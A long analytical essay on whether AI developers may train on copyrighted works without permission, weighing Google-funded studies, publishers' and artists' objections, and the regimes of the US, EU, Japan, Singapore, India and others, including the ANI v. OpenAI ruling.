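Walker said in Singapore that AI could add up to $6 trillion to global GDP over ten years. He then said that Google had commissioned a report from the consultancy Oxford Economics on how copyright rules affect each country's share of AI's value.

The figure appears in the summary of that report, Oxford Economics' *How Copyright Frameworks Influence AI Competitiveness* (2026). It is an estimate of what AI as a whole might contribute, not of the difference between flexible and strict copyright. Someone who heard it in a speech about intellectual property could easily mistake it for an estimate of that difference.

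The consultants assessed how clear and flexible copyright rules were in Australia, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand, and compared the results with how well each country was doing in AI. They assumed, plausibly, that unclear or restrictive rules make training data more expensive and legally riskier, so companies invest elsewhere. Vasilis Douzenis, one of the report's economists, writes in *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation* that the countries with clearer and more flexible rules tended to do better, particularly in research and development.

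Seven countries are far too few to show that copyright made the difference. Singapore has the most flexible rules of the group, but it also has strong research, infrastructure and investment. Australia has the least flexible rules and a modest record in frontier research, yet it has invested heavily in digital infrastructure and adopted AI widely. India, Malaysia and Thailand have shortages of infrastructure, talent or investment that would hold them back under any copyright law. Causation could also run the other way, if governments with a large technology industry write copyright laws to suit it.

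Douzenis acknowledges that many factors explain Australia's position and that legal flexibility is not enough by itself. He also reports that countries with more permissive copyright produced 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures per month than those with more restrictive copyright, but these figures come from research the study cites, not from its own comparison.

Google and the trade association CCIA Europe commissioned *The TDM Equation*, in which Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen put the potential of generative AI in the EU at €1.65 trillion a year. A summary by their firm, Implement Consulting Group, says that €600 billion of this is at risk, €425 billion from "disruptive policy changes" and the rest from regulatory uncertainty and changes. The calculation starts from the current European regime, under which rights holders can already opt out. The study is therefore an argument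 against stricter European rules, and gives no reason to think that Europe needs the output-only rule.

Google also paid for a paper that recommended a very similar rule a year before Google published its own. *AI, Copyright and the Public Good* (Williamson, 2025) concluded that training on publicly available data should count as fair use and that copyright protection should focus on outputs. Williamson's consultancy says on its website that he wrote the paper for Google. In his article about the paper for CEPA, a policy institute, he calls it "my research" and does not mention who paid for it.

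Williamson's main argument is that data is scarce. Models improve when developers increase model size, data and computing power together, so if copyright removes large amounts of text or images, training for longer on the rest won't make up for the loss. He adds that narrower training data could bias models towards cultures that are already overrepresented. These concerns are reasonable, but they only show that developers need a lot of varied material, not that they need it for free.

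He also warns against opt-outs, which he considers too difficult to implement and enforce. Google, which hired him as a consultant to study the question, offers opt-outs as its main concession to website owners.

Google's money does not make these findings false, and Walker disclosed the Oxford commission himself. The more serious problem is that a large estimate of AI's benefits doesn't show whether free training would leave a country better off. That requires an estimate of what free training adds, minus what it costs. The News Media Association's *Big Tech 'Fantasy Economics' Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law* (2026) reports a review of three similar British studies, from Microsoft, a technology trade association and a think tank. The reviewers found that none showed a net gain from a broad exception. The association speaks for publishers who want to be paid, so it is no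 more neutral than Google, but it is right to ask for a net figure.

Free training could also hurt AI developers. A study for the European Parliament (2025) cites evidence that creators produce less once they learn that their works were used in training. If this effect is large, free training would reduce the supply of new material, which Williamson says is already limited.

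## The case for requiring permission to train

Writers, musicians and publishers mostly oppose free training because the work belongs to them, rather than because of its effect on the supply of data. Digital Content Next (DCN) and the News/Media Alliance make this case for news publishers, the Association of American Publishers (AAP) for book and journal publishers, and the Authors Guild for writers. Universal Music and the Recording Industry Association of America make it for music. The Copyright Alliance is an umbrella body for copyright owners in all these trades.

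Not all of these groups claim that training always needs a licence. AAP told the U.S. Copyright Office that training could be fair use in "very limited circumstances". In an October brief in the New York lawsuits against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argued that courts must decide fair use case by case and that the defendants were wrong to read older decisions as giving general permission. In practice, these groups want commercial developers of generative AI to need permission nearly every time.

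Senator Josh Hawley's bill of July 2025 would let people sue an AI developer that trained on their works without "express, informed consent", according to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. IAPP expected the bill to struggle in Congress.

### Copying the whole work

A developer needs a legal justification for the complete copies it makes. Universal Music told the Copyright Office that it could think of "no precedent" for excusing wholesale commercial copying that competes directly with the works copied. AAP complained that calling training fair use "essentially compels authors and publishers to subsidize" AI models. The complaint is reasonable, because developers pay for their other inputs, such as chips, electricity and engineers, even when these are expensive.

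The Copyright Alliance relies heavily on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about a screenprint Andy Warhol made from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. Decades after Warhol made the print, his foundation licensed it to a magazine without Goldsmith's permission. The Court held that the print's new look was not enough to make this use transformative, because the print served substantially the same purpose in the magazine as her photograph could have. Someone who copies a work for a similar purpose needs a further justification, such as parodying that work.

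AI developers may find this justification hard to give. Copyhype (2026), a copyright blog, summarises an argument by the law professor Marketa Trimble that a model needs a vast number of works but rarely needs any particular one. If so, the developer has no special reason to copy Andrea Bartz's novel rather than someone else's. Google's own claim that training content is often "fungible" supports Trimble's argument.

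Developers can answer that they need the collection, which consists of individual works. If every owner could object that the developer might have used someone else's work instead, no large collection would ever be justified.

Even if training needs an excuse, that doesn't show that the excuse fails. To show that it fails, the permission groups have to explain what is wrong with training without permission, which they try to do in their other arguments.

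### The letter to Common Crawl

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that collects billions of web pages a month and gives the archive away. Researchers and AI companies use it. According to The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the archive supplied 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, an early model behind ChatGPT.

In June 2026 DCN's lawyer sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, which Tobitt (2026) describes in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. DCN's members include the Associated Press, Bloomberg, Fox and The New York Times, according to Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*. The lawyer demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting and sharing the members' protected content and remove what it already held, on the principle that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime".

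The principle matters because most owners will do nothing. A permission rule treats that as refusal, while an opt-out rule treats it as consent, even from owners who have never heard of Common Crawl. The News/Media Alliance told the British government that an opt-out rule would turn copyright's fundamentals "upside down", as MediaPost's *Data Mining Loophole* reports. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, also lets authors enjoy their rights without registering or completing any other formality, though it is disputed whether an opt-out counts as one.

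DCN also complained in its letter that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed that it was complying with a publisher's instructions, but later said that the cost of technical problems had prevented it. DCN's lawyers are considering whether such statements amount to misrepresentation. Common Crawl had agreed to remove New York Times articles and had confirmed a similar request from Danish publishers, but The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that articles from both were still available. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, denied lying to publishers and said that nobody had claimed the removals were instantaneous or complete.

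They also disagree about paywalls. Some news sites check for a subscription with a script that runs in the reader's browser. PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl, the AI training data backdoor*, citing an investigation by The Atlantic, reports that Common Crawl's crawler never runs the script, so it can save the full article. Skrenta denies that the crawler goes "behind paywalls". Both accounts could be accurate if the website sends the whole text to anyone who requests the page. A publisher would still say it had offered the article only to subscribers.

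Large publishers have little trouble blocking crawlers. Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* cites a survey in which 79% of 100 news sites already blocked at least one AI training bot. But a block affects only future visits, and Common Crawl's archive contains years of earlier pages. Common Crawl told the British government that whoever trains on the archive should apply the opt-outs, because Common Crawl only collects the pages. An owner who has blocked its crawler therefore depends on every later user of the archive to check whether she has opted out.

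The News/Media Alliance asked for less than DCN did. Its letter, described in *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, asked Common Crawl to prohibit AI uses in its terms, put a warning on its opt-out registry and remove articles when a publisher asked. These demands would fix the opt-out system, whereas DCN objects to having one.

American copyright law allows many uses without permission, which weakens DCN's principle. A reviewer, for example, may quote a novel even if the novelist objects. An opt-out gives owners more than the law requires if training is fair use, and less if it isn't. DCN's principle can't settle whether training is fair use. It works better as an argument about what the law should be, because it shows how much depends on the default.

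Search engines have also long copied pages unless the site's operator objected, and publishers mostly accepted this because search engines sent them readers. Tobitt reports that many news sites now block Common Crawl because they see no comparable benefit from it. This suggests that publishers object partly to how little they get in return, and that some would tolerate an opt-out if they got more.

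### Where developers got the copies

Piracy is the least popular part of AI training. Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, both attacked developers for it at a Senate hearing in July 2025. The Copyright Alliance argues in its brief that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use.

Google now faces this accusation itself. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (2026) reports that the publishers Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google on 10 July 2026 over the training of Gemini. They allege that Google copied books from pirate sites, from paywalled websites, and from files it had received for limited purposes, such as selling the books through Google Play Books. No court has ruled on these allegations. The allegation about files received for limited purposes would be awkward for Google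 even though it doesn't involve piracy, because the publishers had agreed to one use of the files and say Google made another.

Sony Music's July lawsuit against Udio, a company that generates songs, raises a similar problem with the phrase "publicly available". Sony says that Udio trained on 30,117 of its recordings and got many of them by extracting the audio from YouTube videos. Anyone can listen to the songs on YouTube, but Sony never offered them there as files to keep.

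A developer can meet much of this objection by buying the books. In the Bartz case, the court excused Anthropic's scanning of print books it had bought. The $1.5 billion settlement that followed concerned pirated books. Keith Kupferschmid of the Copyright Alliance disputes the ruling on scanned books, saying that a single district court ignored binding precedent. If the ruling is correct, though, the argument about sources gets an author the price of one copy but no right to refuse the book's use in training.

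Piracy is a good reason to reject any version of the output-only rule that would excuse it. Google could accept a requirement that developers obtain training material lawfully, which would be close to its own advice to them, and keep the rest of its proposal. The groups that want training to require permission would still object to training on a book the developer had paid for.

### The market in training licences

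AI developers have started to license copyrighted works, even though they say they don't need permission to train on them. The Copyright Alliance's brief cites agreements between OpenAI and the Associated Press, Amazon and The New York Times, Getty Images and the search company Perplexity, and Universal Music and Stability AI, among others. Copyright owners argue that this market will shrink or disappear if a court or legislature makes training free, because few companies will pay for works they can use without paying.

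The legal support comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, in which researchers at an oil company photocopied journal articles instead of buying more copies. The appeals court in New York ruled that this was not fair use, partly because publishers already had a workable way to sell photocopying licences. The Copyright Alliance says there is now a market for training licences too.

Counting lost licence fees as harm is circular, because an owner loses a fee only if she was entitled to charge it, which is what the court has to decide. The judges in Texaco dealt with this by counting only markets that owners already served or would be likely to develop. That helps, but it gives owners an incentive to create a market so that they can claim to have lost fees in it. The Associated Press came close to this when it told the Copyright Office that one purpose of news content is to license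 it to AI developers, and that training therefore serves the same purpose as the original. By that reasoning, a film studio could defeat fair use for reviews by selling licences to reviewers.

IAPP notes that Judge William Alsup, who decided the Bartz case, thought copyright gave authors no right to the market for training licences, while the Copyright Office thought the loss of that market could count against a developer.

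The deals refute the claim that nobody can license training material, but they are weaker evidence of what developers would pay for permission alone. Universal and Stability announced theirs as an alliance to develop music tools together, so each side was getting more than a right to copy. A news agency may be selling fast access to new stories, which a developer would want even if training were free. The deals also don't solve the problem of licensing the open web.

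### A competitor that copies nothing

One argument is against the output-only rule itself, so Google has less room to compromise on it than on the others. Suppose a developer trains an image model on an illustrator's entire portfolio, and her clients then use the model instead of hiring her. None of the model's pictures copies any of hers. Under the output-only rule she has no claim, because training doesn't require her permission and the outputs don't infringe her copyright.

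Many people told the Copyright Office that they feared this. One artist wrote that AI tools were threatening her ability to get jobs, and that it made her "feel sick" that anyone could take the art she had posted online to build her career. EGAIR, a European artists' group, warned that only the independently wealthy might be able to pursue art, with disabled artists and those with dependents among the worst affected. Three songwriters' and composers' groups predicted that professional creators would nearly disappear within a generation. These groups have a stake in the outcome and may well be wrong about the speed, but their reasoning does not depend on it.

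This problem has already arisen in an American case. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built an AI search engine for legal questions. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, drawing many of their questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its Westlaw service. The search engine answered users only with passages from judicial opinions, which are not protected by copyright. Some law firms switched to it from Westlaw. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the Third Circuit appeals court that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

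On those facts, Thomson Reuters would have had nothing to sue over under the output-only rule. But Ross wanted to replace the service whose headnotes it used, and its product generated no new text. An illustrator whose portfolio is one of millions in a training set has a less direct complaint than Thomson Reuters did.

Not all authors welcome the decision. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance calls it a disservice to fair use and says the court misapplied "merger", the rule that copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea when there are very few ways to express it. It also told the Copyright Office that training is fair use "in the vast majority of cases".

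Gondwe broadens the objection, criticizing Google for deciding in advance which harms count. Most existing laws, he writes, require a specific act, a clearly injured person and a responsible institution. AI can do harm gradually, through many decisions by several companies, so that a person loses income without being able to point to one violation. The illustrator is in this position under the output-only rule, because she would have to identify a picture that copies hers, while her main complaint is that her commissions have stopped.

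He also thinks Google's "language of choice" hides a difference in power. A large media company has lawyers and engineers, while a freelance journalist or a small African publisher may never learn that a developer used their work. He wants lawmakers to ask whether creators can bargain collectively and what rights they can enforce. He says several of the paper's recommendations address real weaknesses in the current system, and he doesn't dismiss it just because Google wrote it.

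However, every law leaves some losses uncovered, often on purpose. A bookshop that loses customers to a better bookshop is harmed but has no legal claim. Gondwe would need to show that losses from AI are more like a wrong than like ordinary competition, and he mostly raises that question in his essay without answering it.

The permission groups answer that the competitor used copies of their work to build the product. This distinguishes the model from the better bookshop, but not from Accolade, which copied Sega's programs to sell rival games and won in court. The groups can reply that a model, unlike Accolade, learns from the writing or drawing that made the work worth buying. The dispute then returns to whether copyright protects the patterns a model extracts.

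Free training also has benefits that a creator's lost income doesn't measure. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), Lee argued that greater access to information serves copyright's constitutional goal of advancing knowledge, and that AI gives creative tools to more people, including people with disabilities. EGAIR was worried about disabled artists too, and both could be right, because AI may help more people make pictures while leaving fewer able to earn a living from it.

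### The Copyright Office's report

The Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments before publishing its May 2025 report on training, which remains the fullest official analysis. The report supports the permission groups on several points but does not adopt their position.

On the first fair use factor, the Office thought that training on a large and varied dataset may be transformative, especially if the model is for research or analysis, but that this is less likely if its outputs compete with the originals. It counted the use of creative works against developers, as well as the copying of entire works unless a sufficiently good purpose required it. It particularly emphasised market harm, including lost sales, lost licence fees and, more controversially, competition from large numbers of works that copy nothing. Digital Watch's *US Copyright Office avoids clear decision on AI and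 fair use* sums up the result as a range from non-commercial research, which may qualify as fair use, to market-ready output from pirated works, which probably won't.

The Office also wrote that training is "rarely the ultimate purpose" of copying and that fair use depends on the overall use. This counts against the output-only rule, which would declare training lawful before anyone knows what the model is for. It counts equally against requiring a licence for all training, because a research model and a commercial song generator could learn from the same recordings and deserve different treatment.

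The US Copyright Office saw some merit in government intervention but preferred to let the licensing market develop, according to Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It did not ask Congress to require licences. It accepted that licensing on the scale some models need would be difficult, but it would consider compulsory licences, under which owners must accept a set fee, only where the market had clearly failed.

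The report's standing has been uncertain ever since. The Office released it as a "pre-publication version", and the next day the Trump administration dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, who sued. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to suspend a lower court's order that keeps her in the job, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026). The Office had not yet published a final version, but the law firm pointed out that it could now do so and that courts might find that version persuasive.

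The White House leans against requiring permission. Trump said in July 2025 that an AI programme can't succeed if it has to pay for every article or book it learns from. A year later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that the administration wants developers to be able to train on publicly available material, but that it had taken no position on whether owners should share in the proceeds.

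Joe Mullin of EFF, a critic of strong copyright, writes in Techdirt's *Copyright office stories* that the Copyright Office has not been a "neutral advocate" in policy debates. But he opposes a bill the House passed in June 2026 that would make the Office's head a presidential appointee, because he thinks it would make the Office more political.

### Claims over outputs as well

Groups that want AI companies to need permission for training also want to control outputs, and some have sued over them. Music publishers who sued Anthropic obtained an agreed court order in January 2025 that requires the company to maintain guardrails against infringing answers. In July 2026 News Corp brought claims against the search company Brave both for copying its articles and for passing summaries and verbatim text to AI companies. The New York Times complained to the Copyright Office about close and sometimes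 verbatim summaries of its journalism.

Google and its opponents agree that a model shouldn't output copies of people's work and that filters are useful, but they disagree about whether that is enough. The Copyright Office found that no guardrail is infallible and that users can get around them, sometimes by accident. Better engineering might solve much of that problem, but it wouldn't satisfy the music publishers. Even if a perfect filter stopped chatbots from printing their lyrics, the publishers would still have had no say in whether a company could use those lyrics to build a model that writes songs.

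## Rules between free training and full permission

Lawmakers can give music publishers some say over training without giving them a veto. The European Union lets copyright owners refuse in advance. India's government has proposed that they be paid whether or not they agree, and California only requires developers to disclose what kinds of material they used. Japan and Singapore come closest to Google's proposal, but both allow the copying only under conditions that the output-only rule would drop.

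### The EU's opt-out

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive contains a general mining exception for works that a developer can lawfully access and whose owners haven't opted out. Lawful access can come from a subscription, or from the work being online for anyone to read with the owner's permission. An owner opts out by expressly reserving the right to mine the work. For works online, the reservation must be in a suitable form, such as a machine-readable one. The developer may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires.

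A separate exception covers scientific research by universities, libraries and museums, and owners can't opt out of that one.

Article 4 suits the web, where most pages belong to people who have no view about training and would be expensive to find. Owners who object can refuse, and a developer that still wants their work has to negotiate. DCN's complaint about Common Crawl also applies to Article 4, because the law treats an owner's silence as consent.

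Google's paper recommends respecting opt-outs only as good practice. Under Article 4, a developer that ignores a valid opt-out loses the exception. Its copies then infringe copyright, and the owner can sue over them without finding an infringing output.

The European opt-out also belongs to the rights holder, not to the website's operator. For works that aren't online, the directive's preamble allows an opt-out by contract or simple declaration. Andrea Bartz or her publisher could therefore try to reserve the rights in a European paperback by printing a notice in it.

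The EU adopted the directive before ChatGPT existed, and lawyers still argue about whether "mining" includes training generative AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 implies that it does, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 reservations. The exception may still not cover a model that retains copies of songs or books, as a Munich court has held. The EU's highest court has yet to rule on Google's chatbot in *Like Company v. Google*.

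### Japan and Singapore

Japan's exception has been in force since 2019. It has no opt-out and does not require lawful access, so its main limits are that the copying must not be for enjoyment of the work and must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained these limits in 2024 guidance that does not bind the courts. A developer loses the exception if it trains a model on a small set of one illustrator's pictures to analyze them but also to make the model reproduce what is creative in them. The exception also doesn't cover copying a database that its owner sells for analysis, because that would unreasonably prejudice the owner.

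The agency takes a similar view of grounding. A company that collects articles so that its system can show their wording to users has an enjoyment purpose, although a separate provision may allow it to show short extracts. Japanese law, which Walker cited as a model, therefore supports his position on training much better than his position on grounding.

The exception in Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 leaves less doubt that it covers training. Its definition of "computational data analysis" includes using a work as an example to improve a computer program, and the Act's own illustration is training a program to recognise images. Owners cannot exclude the exception by contract, so it would still apply if a website's terms forbade AI training.

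The Act is stricter about how developers get and share copies. A developer that gets around a paywall does not have lawful access. One that starts from an infringing copy is protected only if it didn't know the copy was infringing, which would be hard to claim for a company that had deliberately downloaded Library Genesis. A developer may share its copies only to have its results checked or for joint research. An organisation like Common Crawl, which gives its archive to anyone, probably could not rely on the Act's exception.

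Japan and Singapore have accepted most of the argument from non-expressive use, but they have made it a test that developers must pass. If a developer fails, a copyright owner in either country can sue over the training copies alone, which the output-only rule would not allow.

### Payment without a veto

On 8 December 2025, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a blanket licence for AI training that copyright owners could not refuse, in a working paper subtitled "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment". Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed and would pay royalties fixed under the statute, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. Lawful access would include bought books, subscription databases and publicly available material, according to Mondaq's *Mandatory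 Blanket Licence for AI Training*.

IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) describes free mining as the technology companies' preference and voluntary licensing as the creators'. The committee behind the paper rejected both, though Nasscom, the trade body of India's technology industry, dissented in favour of a mining exception.

A compulsory licence addresses the strongest practical objection to requiring permission, that nobody can negotiate with every web page's author. It also pays owners who do nothing, whom an opt-out would not protect. Small developers would get some relief, because royalties would be due only once a product launched commercially, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model*.

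The proposal gives creators less control than the EU does. A songwriter who objects on principle to AI that writes songs would be paid for the use of their work in training but could not refuse it. Publishers that have already negotiated their own deals would lose their main source of leverage, since a developer could train on their work anyway. Dividing the royalties would also be harder than collecting them, because someone would have to work out how much each news report or poem contributed to a model. If Google is right that most single works contribute almost nothing, most payments would be tiny.

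SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026) criticises the proposal for creating new legal rights without analysing the duties and liabilities that would come with them. It also notes that in February 2024 the commerce ministry thought existing law was adequate and that developers needed permission for commercial uses outside the fair dealing exceptions. Less than two years later, the government proposed removing that requirement.

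Indonesia's parliament has sent its government a draft copyright bill that also provides for payment. The Copyright Alliance, summarising reports in July 2026, said the bill would create a right to remuneration for the use of news content and for AI training, and would make training subject either to the country's fair use provisions or to a licence. The summary does not make clear whether a developer whose training counted as fair use would still have to pay.

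The Indonesian bill would also forbid using AI to imitate a creator's "distinctive style". Copyright normally doesn't protect style, so the ban would help an illustrator who loses clients to a model that imitates her style without copying any of her pictures. The ban is a rule about outputs, but not the kind Google has in mind. It could easily forbid too much, because artists have always borrowed each other's styles and a court would have to decide which styles belonged to one person.

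### What developers have to disclose

None of these rules is much use to a copyright owner who doesn't know what a developer copied. Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The law, AB 2013, covers free and paid systems offered to Californians and released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must describe the sources or owners of their datasets, the datasets' rough size and when they collected the data. They must also disclose whether the datasets include copyrighted material and whether they bought or licensed them.

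This is only a "high-level summary" and doesn't have to list individual works. Bartz might learn from it that a company had trained on a collection of novels, but not that hers were among them. Developers still consider it intrusive. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law just before it took effect, arguing among other things that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of training content. Under the European Commission's template, large developers list the top tenth of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much material they took from each. A newspaper can check the list for its own domain, so the list is more useful to it than a general description would be.

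Disclosure doesn't settle whether developers may train without permission, and supporters of almost any rule could accept it. It matters least under the output-only rule, because an owner who found her site on the list could block future crawling but would have no claim over copies already made.

### Britain, Hong Kong and Australia

Britain came close to adopting the European design. In December 2024 its government proposed a commercial mining exception with an opt-out, together with more transparency about training data. Musicians and authors campaigned against it. The government later reported that only 3% of respondents to its online survey supported the proposal, while 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. The respondents were not a representative sample of the public, but such low support made the plan hard to present as a compromise. In March 2026 the government dropped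 the proposal without choosing a replacement.

Hong Kong's government proposed its own exception in 2024. According to the Copyright Alliance, it told interested parties on 23 July 2026 that it was no longer considering one and would instead write best-practice guidelines for developers and copyright owners under existing law.

Australia had already ruled out a mining exception in October 2025. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, went further in a speech on 15 July 2026, saying that no company should train AI on Australian work without the artist's control, and that anything less was "theft". The Copyright Alliance quotes him as including control over "the price and value of their work". Taken literally, this would rule out the Indian proposal as well as Google's, because a creator under a compulsory licence doesn't set the price. But the speech didn't change the existing law, which applies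 to much less training than Albanese's words suggest.

Sag and Yu's "race to the middle" describes these three governments poorly, because each considered a rule in the middle and decided to keep what it had. Malaysia, by contrast, opened a consultation in July 2026 that asked, among other things, whether to introduce a text and data mining exception.

### ANI v. OpenAI

India's courts have taken a different approach from its government. ANI, a Delhi news agency that sells its reports to other news organisations, sued OpenAI in November 2024 for copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and for the answers ChatGPT gave. Publishers and the Indian music industry joined the case on ANI's side. CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC* reports that an Indian startup, Flux Labs, supported OpenAI, arguing that taking only non-expressive elements from data should not infringe copyright.

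In *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026), ANI asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction, an order to stop OpenAI from storing or using ANI's material until the trial. ANI had to show that it had a good case on first impression, that refusing the order would do more harm than granting it, and that money could not repair the damage. Justice Amit Bansal refused the injunction on 24 July 2026.

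On training, he began with a finding that favoured ANI. India's reproduction right has expressly included electronic storage since 1994, and he held that even temporary storage counts, whatever its purpose. OpenAI therefore needed a defence for its training copies. This starting point, which is the same as in *Sega v. Accolade*, is another difficulty for Walker's claim that copyright has always focused on outputs.

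OpenAI claimed fair dealing under the exception for "private or personal use, including research". Unlike American fair use, Indian fair dealing covers only purposes listed in the statute. Justice Bansal held that the research could be commercial, because parliament had written "non-commercial" into several other exceptions but not this one. He then held that training is research. In his view, research is generally an intermediate step, like an academic's reading before writing a book, and machines can now do it for people. Parliament last amended the clause in 2012 and could not have had language models in mind, but he pointed out that India's Supreme Court had once allowed expert evidence on typewriting under an 1872 statute whose drafters hardly knew of typewriters.

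This is a generous reading of the clause. Building a product for millions of customers is a strange example of private or personal use. Most companies also do some research before selling a product, so much commercial copying could pass as research. ANI argues in its appeal that the clause does not permit commercial exploitation at scale (Business Standard, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, 2026).

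The copying also had to be fair. Justice Bansal thought it was, because OpenAI had stored the articles only for training, ChatGPT did not replace ANI's news service, and the technology brought large public benefits. He drew on American decisions about Anthropic and Meta, although he accepted that the American four-factor test does not apply in India. He noted that ANI had produced no evidence of lost subscribers or income, though it could still do so at trial.

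The ruling on answers depended on dates. ANI had given nine examples of ChatGPT answers that it said reproduced its articles. The articles the judge listed appeared in August and September 2024, but he found that training for GPT-4o, the later of the two models he considered, had ended that April. Neither model could have memorised the articles in training, so he inferred that ChatGPT had probably fetched them from the web, which is called grounding.

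ANI did not claim in its written complaint that grounding infringed copyright, and at one point Justice Bansal treated the question as outside the case. But in his conclusion he held provisionally that the grounded answers did not infringe, because they were not substantially similar to the articles.

The judge applied fair dealing only to the stored training copies. He cleared the grounded answers because they were too different from the originals, so the Copyright Alliance is wrong to summarise the decision as excusing both training and grounding as fair dealing. His reasoning about the answers does not excuse the copy a system makes when it fetches an article. On his own view of temporary storage, that copy would probably need an excuse. He also found no sign that OpenAI used ANI's work for anything except training, which is odd because he had inferred that ChatGPT retrieved that work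 to answer questions.

His remaining reasons were practical. ANI had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million in October 2024, which suggested that money could compensate it. An injunction could harm AI development in India and millions of ChatGPT users there. He also held it against ANI that it could have blocked OpenAI's crawlers and hadn't, although India's copyright statute doesn't provide for an opt-out. When ANI replied that its subscribers' websites also carry its articles, he answered that they could block the crawlers too.

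Justice Bansal gave only first impressions in deciding on the injunction, and wrote that they would have "no bearing on the final outcome" of the case. ANI has appealed against the refusal to grant it, and OpenAI has appealed against a finding on the reach of Indian law. The court listed the appeals for 5 December 2026.

Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that the ruling differs from the government's licensing paper. The judge feared that developers could not afford to build language models if they needed licences from "multiple sources", and the government's proposal for a single licence goes some way towards addressing that. The larger conflict is that, if training is already fair dealing, a compulsory licence would charge developers for something they may do for free.

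### Training in one country and answering in another

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law generally applies to copying within its borders. The Berne Convention requires member countries to protect each other's authors, but it doesn't give an author one worldwide right with one set of exceptions. If a company copies a British novel onto a server in Virginia and trains a model there, American law decides whether the training copies are lawful. The novelist can sue in the United States, but Britain's lack of an exception for commercial text and data mining doesn't help her there.

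A model can be trained in one country and answer questions in another. If someone in London asks it a question and it produces two pages of a novel it was trained on, the text appears in Britain, and a British court can judge it under British law. The model itself is a harder case, because it is unclear whether a company that brings it to Britain is importing a copy of the novel or only numbers.

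Two European cases show the effect of where training takes place. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but did not press its claim about training, because the training took place outside Britain. In July 2026 a Munich court treated the outputs of Suno, a music generator, as a German matter but regarded its training as subject to American law, according to the Copyright Alliance.

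A country where few companies train models already has something close to the output-only rule in practice, whatever its statute says about copying. Australia could refuse every exception and still not be able to stop a company in California from training on Australian songs and selling the model in Sydney. This somewhat supports the claim that strict law sends training abroad, but it also means a government gains less than it might expect by refusing an exception.

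Justice Bansal tried to avoid this result. OpenAI had argued that the Indian Copyright Act did not apply because it stored and processed its training data in the United States. He replied that storage there was only the last step in a chain that began when OpenAI accessed ANI's work from India and sent it abroad, and that looking only at the last step would let infringers escape Indian law by moving their servers. The two independent advisers he had appointed disagreed on this point. Adarsh Ramanujan wanted the court to consider the whole process, while Arul George Scaria thought that access from India did not bring training abroad under the Act.

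OpenAI challenged this finding on 21 November. It argues that merely accessing content does not infringe copyright and that Indian law does not apply abroad, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). ANI replies that the training starts with taking content from its website in India.

OpenAI's argument is more orthodox. Copyright gives an owner control over copying, and opening a web page to read it is not normally an infringement. Under the judge's approach, a developer that crawled the whole web might have to obey the copyright law of nearly every country, even where those laws conflict. But his worry is also reasonable, because if OpenAI wins, Indian publishers may have no way to challenge offshore training in their own courts, even though India is one of ChatGPT's biggest markets.

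A legislature can reach developers who train their models abroad by regulating the sale instead of the copying. California's disclosure law applies to systems offered to Californians, wherever the developer trained them. The EU's AI Act requires a copyright policy from anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and its preamble says the duty should apply regardless of where the training took place. Regulators can enforce that duty with fines, but it doesn't give a novelist a European copyright claim over copies made in Virginia.

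India would face the same choice if it adopted its proposed compulsory licence. If Indian copyright law doesn't cover copying on servers abroad, OpenAI could keep training in the United States without a licence, while an Indian startup training at home would have to pay. To charge both, parliament would have to tie the royalty to sales in India rather than to the place of training.

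## Is training fair use in the United States?

Many of the largest AI developers train their models in the United States, so American court rulings will also matter a good deal to authors in countries such as Britain, India and Australia. In its June paper, Google treats the courts' answer on fair use as settled, but Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the question was still open on 5 November.

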